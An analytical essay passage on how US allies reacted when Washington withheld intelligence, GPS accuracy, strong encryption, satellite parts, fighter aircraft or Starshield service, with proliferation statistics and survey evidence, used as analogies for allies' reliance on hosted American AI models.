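In the summer of 1973 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, was angry with the British prime minister, Edward Heath, who had just taken Britain into the European Community and insisted on consulting his new partners before answering American proposals. Kissinger told Nixon that "we should show our teeth" and chose to cut off intelligence, according to the University of Warwick's *Transcript of Nixon phone call reveals depth of collapse* (2011). In a conversation on 9 August about nuclear cooperation with France, he remarked that the British "might buck up" if they knew Washington had another option, according to a record published by the U.S. State Department.

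Historians disagree about how much cooperation actually stopped. Richard Aldrich, in a passage quoted by the blog Western Independent, wrote that the NSA and the CIA had orders to stop exchanges with their British counterparts, and that Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee discussed the problem at four consecutive meetings. GCHQ's director flew to Washington amid panic in London, according to Air Mail's *The Real Special Relationship*. Thomas Robb argues in *A strained partnership* that Washington suspended both intelligence and nuclear cooperation. But *A Most Divisive Year*, a thesis based on archives in both countries, concludes that cooperation between the two bureaucracies continued unabated, and Middle East Eye's *British diplomats probed Kissinger on possible use of force against Saudis* reports that the American agencies largely ignored the order. Both accounts may be partly right,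 since the four committee meetings are good evidence of alarm in London but don't show how many reports were withheld.

Heath retaliated in October, when war broke out in the Middle East and the Americans wanted to fly spy aircraft from British bases. He imposed heavy restrictions on the flights, and the dispute lasted until the summer of 1974. Britain did not start a programme to replace American intelligence, because it already had something the Americans needed and withholding that was quicker and cheaper.

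### New Zealand after the ship ban

In 1985, New Zealand's Labour government refused to admit warships that might carry nuclear weapons. Within days, according to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to NZ*, the United States severed "visible" intelligence and military ties with New Zealand. It soon withdrew its guarantee of the country's security as well.

New Zealand's signals agency, the GCSB, kept its liaison officer at the NSA. The GCSB's first director wrote that powerful people in Washington wanted a complete break, and that the head of the NSA argued against damaging the five-nation arrangement. New Zealand's access to American intelligence still shrank a good deal. The NSA asked the other members to remove American material from whatever they passed to New Zealand, so Australia and Britain could not make up the loss. The GCSB went on sharing its own intercepts with its allies,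 and a single New Zealand station intercepted 165,174 messages in the year to 1986.

The government gave the GCSB more money and staff, and in 1987 it decided to build a satellite interception station at Waihopai, partly to depend less on others. Prime Minister David Lange announced it that December, according to Reuters' *New Zealand Plans Own Intelligence Unit* (1987), and it opened in September 1989 with one dish. The agency had first considered the idea in 1979, six years before the quarrel, so exclusion probably only hastened the project. The station could not replace the American system, and the GCSB acknowledged that its own stations could not sustain the burden if it lost all American collection. The Heritage Foundation's *Dealing with Wayward New Zealand* claimed that the country's military capability had declined for lack of intelligence and joint training, although the foundation,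 a conservative American think tank, was arguing for keeping the penalty in place.

New Zealand never dropped the ban. According to an American diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks published, Washington quietly restored full intelligence access in August 2009, 24 years after restricting it.

### Maximator

Some allies outside the Five Eyes formed their own signals intelligence group, Maximator. Denmark proposed the cooperation to Sweden and West Germany in 1976, and the Netherlands joined in 1978 and France in 1985. *Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020) revealed the group's existence from Dutch sources. Electrospaces' *A unique note from the BND about European SIGINT alliances* (2020) describes a handwritten note by a German intelligence employee that added details about Maximator and a second European alliance.

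Jacobs reports that Maximator's members were motivated mainly by cost. Governments had begun sending messages by satellite, intercepting them required expensive dishes, and the members could save money by dividing the targets. The group did not form in response to an American cut-off, and Sweden was not an American ally. Maximator is therefore weak evidence that being placed in a lower tier drives allies to build their own capabilities, but it does show that mid-sized states can pool enough skill to do serious intelligence work.

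Maximator turned down several applicants, allegedly including Norway, Spain and Italy, because members thought they lacked the expertise. Members exchanged intercepted messages and details of how cipher machines worked, but each country was supposed to do its own decryption so that no partner could feed it invented intelligence. A country that relies on someone else's hosted AI model gives up that kind of check.

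Much of the group's success came from a secret the United States shared with West Germany. The CIA and the West German foreign intelligence service, the BND, jointly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold deliberately weakened cipher machines to much of the world. The BND told its Maximator partners how the machines worked. Argentina was using them in 1982, when GCHQ, which had neglected Argentina, asked European countries for help. According to a source directly involved, a Dutch specialist went to GCHQ and explained the algorithm. A BND account assumes the British got the method from the Americans, and they may have asked both. If the Dutch account is right, a top-tier member got the method from a country in the tier below.

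### Being cut off and being spied on

Farrell and Newman's distinction between shutting users out of a network and watching what they do in it applies to intelligence, where an ally can be both a partner and a target. Belgium belonged to NATO but was left out of Maximator, and it bought weakened cipher machines that let both Maximator and the Five Eyes read its messages. When Turkey, also in NATO, sought new cipher machines, the United States wanted it to get weakened ones, but West Germany objected. The Americans went through a Dutch security authority instead, and the Dutch company Philips built a special weakened model. Nobody told the Dutch codebreakers, who then faced questions from their Maximator partners about strange new Turkish traffic.

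The best-known case came in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the NSA spied on many of the third parties it worked with. That October the German government said the Americans might have monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. It asked for a no-spying agreement, but Washington refused. In 2014 Germany decided to drop the American company Verizon from a government network contract and told the CIA's chief in Berlin to leave. But German and American agencies kept working together. In 2015 it emerged that the BND had been searching its own intercepts with terms supplied by the NSA, some aimed at European targets.

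An ally that fears exclusion needs another source, while one that fears surveillance needs equipment and communications that the other state cannot read. Dropping Verizon did nothing to secure Germany's supply of American intelligence, and Waihopai did not stop anyone from reading New Zealand's cables. With AI, a second hosted supplier in another country protects against a cut-off but lets a second foreign company see the ally's questions. Running an open-weight model on the ally's own computers helps with both problems, which is a further reason to expect most allies to try it first.

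### French and German satellites

Satellite imagery is the clearest case of European allies learning to produce their own intelligence. During the 1991 Gulf war France relied on American pictures, and its defence minister, Pierre Joxe, said afterwards that French forces would have been almost blind without their allies. France launched its first military reconnaissance satellite, Helios 1A, in 1995. The war strengthened the case for the programme, but France had already approved it in the mid-1980s. France also had its own nuclear missiles, which gave it good reason to want its own pictures of targets.

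Germany is a better test. In 1995 it agreed to help pay for the next French satellites, then withdrew for lack of money. During the 1999 Kosovo war, German officials found that the United States was sharing only some of its intelligence with them. In 2001 Germany ordered five SAR-Lupe radar satellites, which can take images through cloud and at night. They were launched between 2006 and 2008 and cost a few hundred million euros. France and Germany agreed to exchange French optical images for German radar images, so each got both kinds for roughly the price of one.

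Germany declined to buy an independent intelligence capability when it seemed a luxury, but bought one after a war in which access to American intelligence was rationed. This is the closest case here to a lower tier driving an ally to build its own capability, though Germany built only one and kept receiving every other kind of American intelligence.

### Six days in March 2025

Ukraine has no defence treaty with the United States, but it depended on American intelligence more than most treaty allies do. On 5 March 2025, five days after a public quarrel between President Trump and President Zelensky, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. The American satellite company Maxar also disabled Ukrainian accounts on a US government image service. British newspapers reported that the UK had been told not to pass on American intelligence, just as the NSA had asked New Zealand's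 partners to withhold it forty years earlier. A top-tier ally is therefore a poor backup for a country that has been cut off, because it needs American permission to share much of the intelligence it holds.

Washington resumed sharing on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted a US proposal for a thirty-day ceasefire. The pause appears to have worked as coercion. Ukraine had some other sources, including radar satellite images from the Finnish company ICEYE. A Ukrainian charity had paid for the images through a public appeal in 2022.

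Europe's response lasted much longer than the pause. France said it would keep supplying intelligence, and on 6 March it launched a third satellite of the generation that succeeded Helios, though the date had been fixed before the quarrel. In September 2025 Germany announced €35 billion for military space by 2030, and in December it signed a contract worth about €1.7 billion for radar images from a joint venture between ICEYE and the German arms company Rheinmetall. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services said they had become more careful about what they told the Americans. In January 2026 President Macron claimed that France now provided two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence, and that a year earlier the great majority had been American. He had an interest in giving a high figure, and the share of reports a country supplies does not show how valuable they are. Europe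 still has no equivalent of the American satellites that detect missile launches.

Russia's invasion would have raised European spending on satellites even without the six-day pause, so the pause explains at most part of the increase. It probably affected what Europeans chose to buy more than how much they spent.

| Case | What the leading state withheld | The ally's other route | Furthest step on the hedging scale | Time taken | Readmission |
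|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1973 | Some intelligence, amount disputed | Its own collection, and its bases as leverage | 0, no new preparation | No programme followed | Within weeks |
| New Zealand, 1985 | American reports, including those held by partners | Its own stations | 1, a partial fallback | 4 years to Waihopai | Full access in 2009 |
| Maximator, 1976 | Second-party rank | Each other, and Crypto AG's secrets | 3, for some diplomatic traffic | 9 years to full membership | None |
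| France and Germany, satellites | Control over images, and some of the images | Their own satellites, with exchanges | 3, for images only | About 9 years each | Never fully cut off |
| Germany, 2013 | A promise not to spy | Domestic network suppliers | 1 | About 1 year | Promise refused |
| Ukraine, 2025 | Reports and images | European states and companies | 1 for Ukraine, 3 in prospect for images in Germany | 9 months to the German contract | After 6 days |

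### Can reports stand in for a single tool?

A sceptic could object that the satellite cases overstate how readily allies would build their own frontier models. Intelligence consists of thousands of separate reports, so an ally can replace some, do without others and still have most of what it needs. A frontier model is a single tool, and spending a tenth of what one costs does not give an ally an independent capability that is a tenth as useful. SAR-Lupe was affordable because radar images are a self-contained product, and AI may not divide into products like that.

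The objection is largely right about satellites, but two parts of the intelligence record come closer to a single tool. One is Crypto AG, whose rigged cipher machines exposed the communications of more than a hundred countries. Its owners told a few trusted partners how the machines worked but left them to develop their own decryption methods, much as a developer might share a model's weights but not its training method. The other is the American collection system as a whole, which no ally has replaced in eighty years. New Zealand considered what replacing it would involve and concluded that it could not manage the task.

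Allies, then, have built their own versions of the separable parts of intelligence sharing when an episode made the risk vivid and the price was modest, but they have stayed in the wider arrangement and accepted their rank. AI is probably easier to divide than the objection assumes, because an ally can train a smaller model for one urgent job, such as searching its own networks for weaknesses, and rent a general model for the rest. How well that works depends on whether the specialised model can match a general one at the same job, and it may not with cyber tools, where general models currently lead.

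## Satellite navigation, encryption and fighter aircraft

A leading state can also give an ally a finished product while keeping a better version or an off switch for itself. The ally then uses the product every day and plans around it, as it would with a hosted AI model.

### GPS and the blurred signal

The American military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose satellites broadcast signals that anyone can use for free to find their position. Until 2000, American and allied militaries had a precise, encrypted signal, while the Pentagon deliberately made the signal for everyone else less accurate, a practice it called selective availability. Civilian receivers could be off by as much as 100 metres.

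According to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to SEC(2004)640* (2004), the European Commission set out a strategy for satellite navigation in January 1998 and proposed a European system, Galileo, a year later. On 1 May 2000 President Clinton ended the deliberate degrading of civilian GPS signals. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), he said that civilian accuracy would improve up to tenfold, benefiting safety, science and commerce. Some people in the industry suspected another motive. One message quoted in Aviation Today's *The real reason selective availability was turned off* (2000) described the aim as "pulling the rug out from under those upstart Europeans", but the decision did not stop Galileo.

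Europe kept building its own system because the improved GPS signal was no more dependable. In his statement, Clinton also mentioned that the United States had shown it could deny GPS region by region when its security was threatened. He had ended the routine degradation of the signal but kept the power to cut users off, so p in the decision rule had not changed.

American objections then gave Europeans a fresh reason to worry. On 1 December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to several EU defence ministers that Galileo's signals would overlap with the M-code, a new military GPS signal. Space Daily's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) quotes his concern about keeping GPS available in a crisis while denying similar capabilities to adversaries. The overlap was a real problem because the United States wanted to jam every navigation signal except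 its own in a war, and it couldn't jam Galileo's signals without disrupting the M-code on the same frequencies.

The Commission thought the problem could be solved and that the letter was mainly meant to protect an American monopoly. Its reply, which appears in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002), warned that without Galileo Europe would lose its autonomy in defence within 20 to 30 years. It also complained that an American company would not sell the decryption chips for military receivers separately, so customers had to buy complete receivers at 10 to 50 times the price. This resembles the hold-up problem, in which the press owner exploits the publisher's dependence on the press to charge more.

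The department that wrote this was asking for money, so its warnings deserve some skepticism. European governments were less sure. Their transport ministers failed to agree on Galileo that December, and the EU summit postponed the decision until March. The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite* reported that around the same time President Chirac of France warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they abandoned such projects. In March 2002 the ministers released the development money. American pressure probably helped the supporters, but a deadline also helped. Europe had applied for its frequencies in February 2001 and would lose them unless it had a satellite broadcasting within five years. It launched one about seven weeks before the deadline.

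The Commission had also complained that the Americans were avoiding talks until they could see whether Galileo would go ahead. They negotiated once Europe had funded it. Under the agreement of June 2004, Europe moved its signals clear of the M-code, and the two sides adopted a common civilian signal so that one receiver could use both systems. The European Commission's *Galileo GPS Agreement* (2004) presented this as Galileo's chance to become the world standard for civilian navigation. The agreement fits Volpe's argument that an unfinished programme can bring leverage, but Europe also made a concession, since the United States can now jam Galileo on a battlefield without harming its own military signal.

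Galileo was supposed to be complete in 2008. A plan to have private companies share the cost collapsed in 2007, and Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Lambastes Galileo Satellite Navigation Program* reported that the project was five years late and €2.25 billion over its projected cost of €3.33 billion. French auditors later put the total cost at about $11 billion, according to ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget*. Services began in December 2016, nearly 19 years after the Commission's first strategy.

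Galileo works well. Most new smartphones use it alongside GPS, and since 2023 it has broadcast free corrections that can reduce errors to about 20 centimetres. Few people noticed when it failed for about a week in July 2019, because their receivers kept using GPS.

Industrial ambition alone might have led Europe to build Galileo even with full, dependable access to GPS. But the project was struggling for money, and its supporters kept citing the fear of a cut-off, so I would count it as partly driven by the US ability to deny access. A fairly small fear was enough partly because the cost to each state was low. Eleven billion dollars over roughly 26 years, shared among 28 member states, comes to about $15 million per state per year. Unlike an AI model, Galileo also keeps its value when its rival improves, since a position accurate to a metre remains useful.

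### Encryption in exported software

Encryption software scrambles a message with a key, a string of binary digits, or bits. Someone without the key has to try every possible one, and each extra bit doubles the work. In the early and mid-1990s American companies could freely export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits long, while Americans could use 128 bits. Trying every 128-bit key takes 2^88 (about 300 million billion billion) times as long as trying every 40-bit key. The rules put foreigners in a tier whose messages the National Security Agency could read.

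People outside the NSA could also break the 40-bit encryption that the United States allowed in exported software. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days to break a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape browser, using idle computers at his laboratory. As a compromise, IBM gave the export version of Lotus Notes 64-bit keys but included 24 of the bits in a form that only the NSA could read, so the agency had to guess only the other 40. The Swedish government, which used the program, learned of this in 1997.

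Cheap foreign substitutes appeared quickly. Two Australian programmers, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, wrote a free version of Netscape's security protocol in 1995, the year the protocol came out. A German company, Brokat, sold banks an add-on that gave customers 128-bit encryption in an American browser. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and his colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

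Washington relaxed its export controls in stages. It let banks have stronger products from 1997, raised the general limit to 56 bits in 1998, and in January 2000 allowed retail software with keys of any length after a one-time review. American companies had lobbied hard, arguing that the controls lost them sales without weakening foreign security. The allies' step 3 cost them almost nothing, because the mathematics was published and the software was easy to copy, as open-weight AI models are now. The substitutes were most useful in giving Washington a reason to relax the controls. Brokat lost its advantage when the rules changed and became insolvent in 2001, although overpriced acquisitions had more to do with the insolvency.

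### Satellites without American parts

In 1996 two American satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, helped China investigate failed rocket launches, and Congress concluded that the advice could improve Chinese missiles. From March 1999 Congress classed commercial communications satellites as munitions. A foreign operator then needed a State Department licence to buy an American satellite, and often to discuss one. The rule also covered foreign satellites with American parts, so a French satellite with one American component could not launch on a Chinese rocket without American permission.

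The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, designed a satellite intended to contain no controlled American parts. China launched the first in 2005, six years after the rule changed. The design was expensive to maintain for a small market. In 2013 Aeroflex, an American supplier, paid $8 million to settle charges that included exporting controlled parts without licences. Some of those parts had ended up in the satellites, which their makers had thought were free of them, and Thales Alenia dropped the line.

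People who wanted the controls repealed pointed to market share, but their figures vary. Ryan Zelnio, writing in The Space Review in 2006, put the American share of the market at 83% before the change and 50% after it. Industry revenue figures show a smaller fall, from about 63% to a little over 40%. A few contracts could swing either measure, because the telecoms crash after 2000 left manufacturers with very few orders. European makers had been catching up since the 1980s, and a weak euro made their satellites cheaper around 2000. The American company Space Systems/Loral won a large share of orders at the end of the decade, with the controls still in force. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, companies estimated that the rules had lost them between $1 billion and $2 billion in sales from 2009 to 2012, but they had an interest in reporting high losses.

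The controls clearly led manufacturers to design satellites without American parts, since nobody had another reason to. The controls probably caused some of the lost market share, but I don't think we can tell from the data how much. Congress reversed the policy in January 2013, and most communications satellites left the munitions list in November 2014.

### Japan and the F-22

In 1997 Congress barred the sale of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, to any foreign government. Members feared that its stealth technology would leak. Japan asked to buy it in the following decade to replace fighters dating from the 1960s, but Washington kept the ban. In 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, decided to end production at 187 operational aircraft.

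The link between that refusal and the Global Combat Air Programme, the joint fighter project that Japan, Britain and Italy announced in December 2022, is weak. Japan filled the place meant for the F-22 by ordering a different American stealth fighter, the F-35, in 2011, and in 2018 it raised its planned F-35 fleet to 147. The joint fighter is meant to replace another aircraft, the F-2, from 2035.

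The F-2's history is a better explanation. Japan wanted to build a domestic fighter in the 1980s, but Washington pressed it into a joint project based on the American F-16, then refused to hand over the source code for the flight controls. Japanese engineers wrote their own, and the aircraft cost several times as much as an F-16. When Japan planned the successor, it required the freedom to modify the aircraft and turned down a Lockheed Martin proposal that combined features of the F-22 and F-35. Lack of control over upgrades therefore seems to have mattered more to Japan than being refused the best model. That control is expensive. Italy's defence ministry estimated in early 2026 that its share of developing the successor would cost €18.6 billion, up from an estimate of €6 billion five years earlier.

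### The F-35's software, and Turkey's removal

The countries that helped pay for the F-35 wanted its source code. In 2006 Britain threatened to leave the programme over access to the code. President Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair then promised that Britain could operate, upgrade and maintain its aircraft on its own, but in 2009 an American programme official confirmed that no partner would get the code. Partners instead got laboratories in the United States, where their staff can prepare the data files that let the aircraft recognise enemy radars. Israel negotiated the right to add its own electronic equipment.

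In March 2025, after the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, European politicians worried publicly that the F-35 had a "kill switch". The Pentagon denied it. Even without one, the aircraft depends on American spare parts and software updates, and a fleet cut off from them would lose its usefulness over months. Britain nevertheless announced an order for 12 more in June 2025. Spain ruled the aircraft out that August in favour of European ones, but it had never been a partner in the F-35 programme.

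Turkey joined the F-35 programme as a partner in 2002, planned to buy 100 of the aircraft and made hundreds of their parts. In July 2019 it took delivery of a Russian air defence system, the S-400. Within a week the United States expelled it from the programme, arguing that the system's radar could be used to learn how to detect the F-35. Turkey had started developing its own fighter, KAAN, in 2010, when it was still expecting its F-35s. The expulsion gave the project more urgency and money, and KAAN first flew in February 2024. The first KAANs use American engines, and in September 2025 Turkey's foreign minister complained that Congress was holding up the licences. Turkey also agreed in 2025 to buy 20 Eurofighters from Britain.

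### The speed limit over Ukraine

Starlink is a network of thousands of low-orbit satellites that the American company SpaceX runs to provide internet access. Ukraine uses its military version, Starshield, to guide drones. On 14 October 2026 Ukrainian terminals began to lose their connection whenever they moved faster than about 160 km/h. Whoever imposed this limit left troops on the ground able to talk to each other, but stopped interceptor drones from catching Russian attack drones.

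Ukraine's defence ministry recorded full speed again on 24 October, with stable connections above 400 km/h, according to ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink satellite access is fully back after weeklong disruption* (2026). The limits returned in November along the front line and in occupied territory, according to The Straits Times' *Zelenskiy says restrictions still in place on Starshield, hampering operations inside Ukraine* (2026).

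It is less certain who was responsible. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, according to *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (The Straits Times, 2026). The administration was then pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries, because of fuel prices before the midterm elections. President Trump said "I didn't do that", and his officials pointed to SpaceX. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that the government owns Starshield and decides its limits. SpaceX gave Ukraine a technical explanation for the November episode, according to *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026). The three officials' account and the timing make a political order the most likely cause in October, but the cause in November is still uncertain.

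Ukraine had no substitute for Starlink ready. In The Straits Times' *Can Europe step in as Ukraine struggles with Starlink* (2026), the satellite consultant Christian Freiherr von der Ropp says terminals for the European network OneWeb are too heavy, bulky and power-hungry for the front. Starlink's terminals can't connect to OneWeb, so Ukraine would have to replace thousands of them. The EU's planned network, IRIS², has a budget of about €10.6 billion and is years from operating. Germany is developing its own military constellation. Canada has a CA$2.3 billion contract for secure communications on Telesat's Lightspeed network, which Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup*, describes as part of a wider search among allies for alternatives. All these projects began before October, so they don't show a response to the outage. It would be better evidence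 if governments added money or brought dates forward in their next budgets.

### Cost, time and quality

| Case | What the leading state withheld | The ally's other route | Furthest step on the hedging scale | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Civilian accuracy until 2000, and any guarantee of service | Galileo | 3 | Full accuracy in 2000, signal agreement in 2004 |
| Encryption | Keys longer than 40 bits, later 56 | Foreign programmers and companies | 3 | 2000 |
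| Communications satellites | Sales and parts without a munitions licence | European manufacturers | 3, with hidden American parts | 2014 |
| F-22, Japan | The aircraft | The F-35, then a joint fighter | 2, aiming for 3 | None, production ended |
| F-35 software | Source code | Laboratories in the United States | 0 or 1 | Partial, through the laboratories |
| F-35, Turkey | The aircraft, from 2019 | KAAN, and Eurofighters | 2, aiming for 3 | None by the end of 2025 |
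| Starshield, Ukraine | Use at high speed | OneWeb, poorly suited | 1 | After 10 days, then new limits |

The alternatives differ far more in cost than in the seriousness of the denial behind them.

| Alternative | Cost | Years to an alternative | Did it match the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo | About $11bn to 2020 | Nearly 19 from the first strategy | Yes, for civilian use |
| Foreign encryption | Very small | Under 1 | Yes |
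| Satellites without American parts | Not public | 6 | Yes in service, but not fully free of American parts |
| Japan's joint fighter | €18.6bn for Italy's share of development alone | 26 from the end of F-22 production plans, if it arrives in 2035 | Unknown |
| KAAN | Not public | 14 from the project's start to a first flight | Not yet, and it needs American engines |
| IRIS² | About €10.6bn planned | None in service | Unknown |

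Encryption was the only case in which allies could get an equally good substitute quickly and cheaply, and the only one in which the product was pure information. Where the product was hardware, an ally that began work on a substitute after the denial could expect to wait a decade or more, unless one of its companies already made something similar, as Alcatel did.

### Denials after which nobody built anything

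Like the nuclear histories, those tables favour well-known cases. Galileo and KAAN are well known because allies went on to develop them, while a refusal that an ally simply accepted leaves little record. Suppose that a leading state refuses allies 40 times, and four of those refusals lead to a rival system. A table of those four and one quiet case would suggest that 80% of refusals produce rivals, when the true figure is 10%.

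The remedy is to start with cases where the United States refused access. Its ban on F-22 exports applied to every ally, and at least three, Australia, Israel and Japan, showed interest in the aircraft. Instead of building their own fighters, Australia bought American Super Hornets and F-35s, and Israel bought F-35s. Japan is the only one of the three developing a new fighter, and it had reasons other than the ban.

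Allies showed a similar split in how they responded to American limits on armed drones. Italy asked the United States to arm its Reaper drones around 2011, waited about four years for approval and developed no armed drone of its own in the meantime. Turkey, which failed to get armed American drones, developed the Bayraktar TB2 and now exports it widely. Turkey needed the drones at once because it was fighting an insurgency at home, while Italy could wait.

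The clearest case is the EU's refusal of Britain. After Britain voted to leave, the EU excluded it from the security work on Galileo's encrypted government signal, although British companies had helped to build the system. In 2018 Prime Minister Theresa May announced a £92 million study of a British rival. The government expected the system to cost between £3 billion and £5 billion, and cancelled the plan in September 2020. Britain had the money, the engineers and a public grievance, but its forces still had the American military signal, so an independent system would have prevented very little additional loss.

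In each of these cases, the ally that built nothing of its own had a tolerable substitute from a supplier it still trusted, usually the United States itself. Allies may have no such substitute for AI if Washington restricts every American developer at the same time. Even a full list of refusals would miss the allies that never asked because they expected to be refused.

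## Statistical studies of proliferation and surveys of allied trust

Statistical studies can avoid the bias towards famous cases by including every country, even those that never tried to build nuclear weapons. Political scientists have done such studies since the early 2000s. Other researchers have surveyed people in allied countries about how far they trust the United States and whether they want their own nuclear weapons. Nearly all of this work concerns military threats and protection, so it bears on AI only by analogy, and some findings carry over much better than others.

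### Counting every country

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, covered 154 countries from 1945 to 2000. For each year they classed each country as not interested in nuclear weapons, exploring them, pursuing them or having acquired them. They then used hazard models to estimate the chance that a country would take the next step in a given year if it had not already done so, and how that chance varied with the country's wealth, enemies and alliances. Countries were more likely to move towards a bomb if they were economically developed, faced serious external threats, lacked a great power's protection and traded little with the rest of the world.

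Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*, separate starting a weapons programme from possessing a weapon, because a country has to do the first before the second. In the article itself, they found that threats mattered at both stages. Technical capacity helped to explain which countries started a programme, while economic strength and domestic politics helped to explain which ones went on to possess a weapon. The same split makes sense for AI, since plenty of governments can train a modest model but few could pay for one frontier model after another.

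### Seventeen programmes

Statistical methods work badly on rare events, and countries very rarely seek nuclear weapons. In a later chronology, the political scientist Philipp Bleek counted 31 countries that had explored nuclear weapons, 17 that had pursued them and 10 that had acquired them. Singh and Way's 154 countries would give about 8,600 country-years if all of them had existed for the whole period, but many became independent partway through, so 6,000 is a reasonable round figure. Seventeen programmes in 6,000 country-years is about one for every 350.

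An invented example shows how fragile the estimates are. Suppose half of those country-years belong to countries with a protector, and 5 of the 17 programmes began in protected countries and 12 in unprotected ones. Protection would appear to cut the rate of new programmes by 58%. But if protection had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 14% of the time, which most researchers would consider too often to rule out chance.

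Classifying a country as protected is a judgement call, and changing the classification of two of the seventeen countries can turn a strong finding into no finding. If two of the five protected countries count as unprotected, the split becomes 3 to 14, the apparent reduction grows to 79%, and chance would produce a result at least as strong only about 1% of the time. If two of the twelve unprotected countries count as protected instead, the split becomes 7 to 10, the apparent reduction shrinks to 30%, and chance would produce a result at least as strong 63% of the time.

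Forecasters have the same shortage of cases. PNNL, an American government laboratory, built a model to predict proliferation, but so few states were in any stage in a given year that its researchers had to test the predictions against past years as well.

### Why the studies disagree about protection

In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) combined statistics on many countries with a case study of South Korea and concluded that guarantees significantly reduce an ally's inclination to seek nuclear weapons. However, the political scientist Lauren Sukin, reviewing the literature in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, describes the evidence from Singh and Way and from Jo and Gartzke as mixed, and reports that Matthew Fuhrmann found no such effect.

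Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers decide which countries have a protector. Most of these studies used a list of formal defence pacts. That list leaves out the 1953 treaty between the United States and South Korea, because the Korean War never formally ended, but includes 1945 pacts between the United States and Latin American countries that involved no nuclear promise. Bleek and Lorber included South Korea, excluded the Latin American pacts, and got the strongest result. Their coding seems closer to what a guarantee means, though it is slightly worrying that the result depends on it. A list of treaties also doesn't show how much each ally trusts the promise. Estonia and Britain are covered by the same NATO article but may trust it to quite different degrees.

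Start dates are a similar problem. South Korea's weapons agencies date from 1970 and its secret nuclear programme from 1972, so whether its pursuit of nuclear weapons began before or after the American troop cut of 1971 depends on which date a researcher picks.

The hardest problem is that protectors choose whom to protect. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a threatened country has a 20% chance of starting a programme, a safe country has a 2% chance, and a guarantee halves the risk. If Washington guarantees all the threatened countries and none of the safe ones, 10% of protected countries start programmes and only 2% of unprotected ones do. Simply comparing the two groups would make protection appear to make a programme five times as likely, when it halves the risk. Researchers adjust for threat, but they measure it crudely, for instance by counting past military disputes. A study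 of AI access would face the same problem, because Washington will probably offer early access first to allies with strong AI industries, which are also the allies most able to build their own models.

Reiter (2014), in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguished three forms of protection, namely alliances, nuclear weapons stationed abroad and troops stationed abroad. He argued that all three can ease an ally's fear of abandonment, but that a threatened state may refuse some of them, particularly foreign nuclear weapons, for fear of being drawn into a war. The AI equivalents might be a written promise of access and a copy of the model installed in the ally's own data centre. There are too few cases to compare these AI commitments statistically.

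### Help, dependence and sanctions

Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that countries that received sensitive transfers, meaning weapon designs, bomb-grade material, or plants for enrichment and reprocessing, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. If refusing to help allies drove them to build weapons, countries that got help should have built them less often. China's history fits Kroenig's finding, since Soviet factories and training sped up a programme that the leadership had already approved.

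*Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) gives some reason to think that countries do not ask for civilian nuclear help only because they already want a bomb. Using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, Fuhrmann found that suppliers' decisions had little to do with preventing proliferation and more to do with strategic interests, such as strengthening allies. In a companion study, he linked civilian help to a higher chance of a later weapons programme, especially for countries in military disputes. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) disputes that link, arguing that a power programme gives a country more technical ability but also makes a secret weapons project easier to detect and sanctions more painful.

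Kroenig's result suggests that a leading state makes it easier for allies to develop their own AI if it shares weights and training methods, but not if it offers only hosted access. Miller's argument suggests that an ally whose hospitals and banks run on American models has more to lose by provoking Washington. Neither finding supports the idea that allies build a capability because it was withheld from them. But the nuclear studies are weak evidence about what happens when a leading state cuts off a tool already in daily use, because few countries have relied on another's nuclear technology in that way.

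Miller's earlier paper, "The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions" (2014), analysed countries from 1950 to 2000 together with his own list of American sanctions. Sanctions rarely stopped a programme already under way, which made them look useless. Miller argued that their success was invisible because, from the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible, states that depended heavily on the United States mostly did not start programmes. The states that went ahead and were sanctioned had little to lose. No comparable American law bars an ally from training its own AI model, so this deterrent is missing, although Washington could create something like it through its control over chips.

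### An experiment in South Korea

Unlike regressions on historical data, a survey experiment lets the researcher vary one factor at random. Sukin (2020), in *Credible Nuclear Security Commitments Can Backfire*, used one to test the idea that allies who trust their protector don't want their own nuclear weapons. She surveyed South Koreans in 2018 and 2019, telling some that the United States was very likely to respond with nuclear weapons to a North Korean attack and others that it was unlikely to.

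In the 2019 survey, support for a national nuclear weapon was 71% among people who read that American nuclear retaliation was very likely and 58% among those who received no such information. Sukin (2021) explains in *Yongusil 103* that many respondents feared abandonment by the United States less than they feared it would start a nuclear war on their territory. They saw a Korean bomb as a way to take that decision away from the United States. One wanted it "to contain the United States". Sukin calls this fear "unwanted use", which is close to Snyder's entrapment, except that the war would be over the ally's own security and the protector would be the reckless one.

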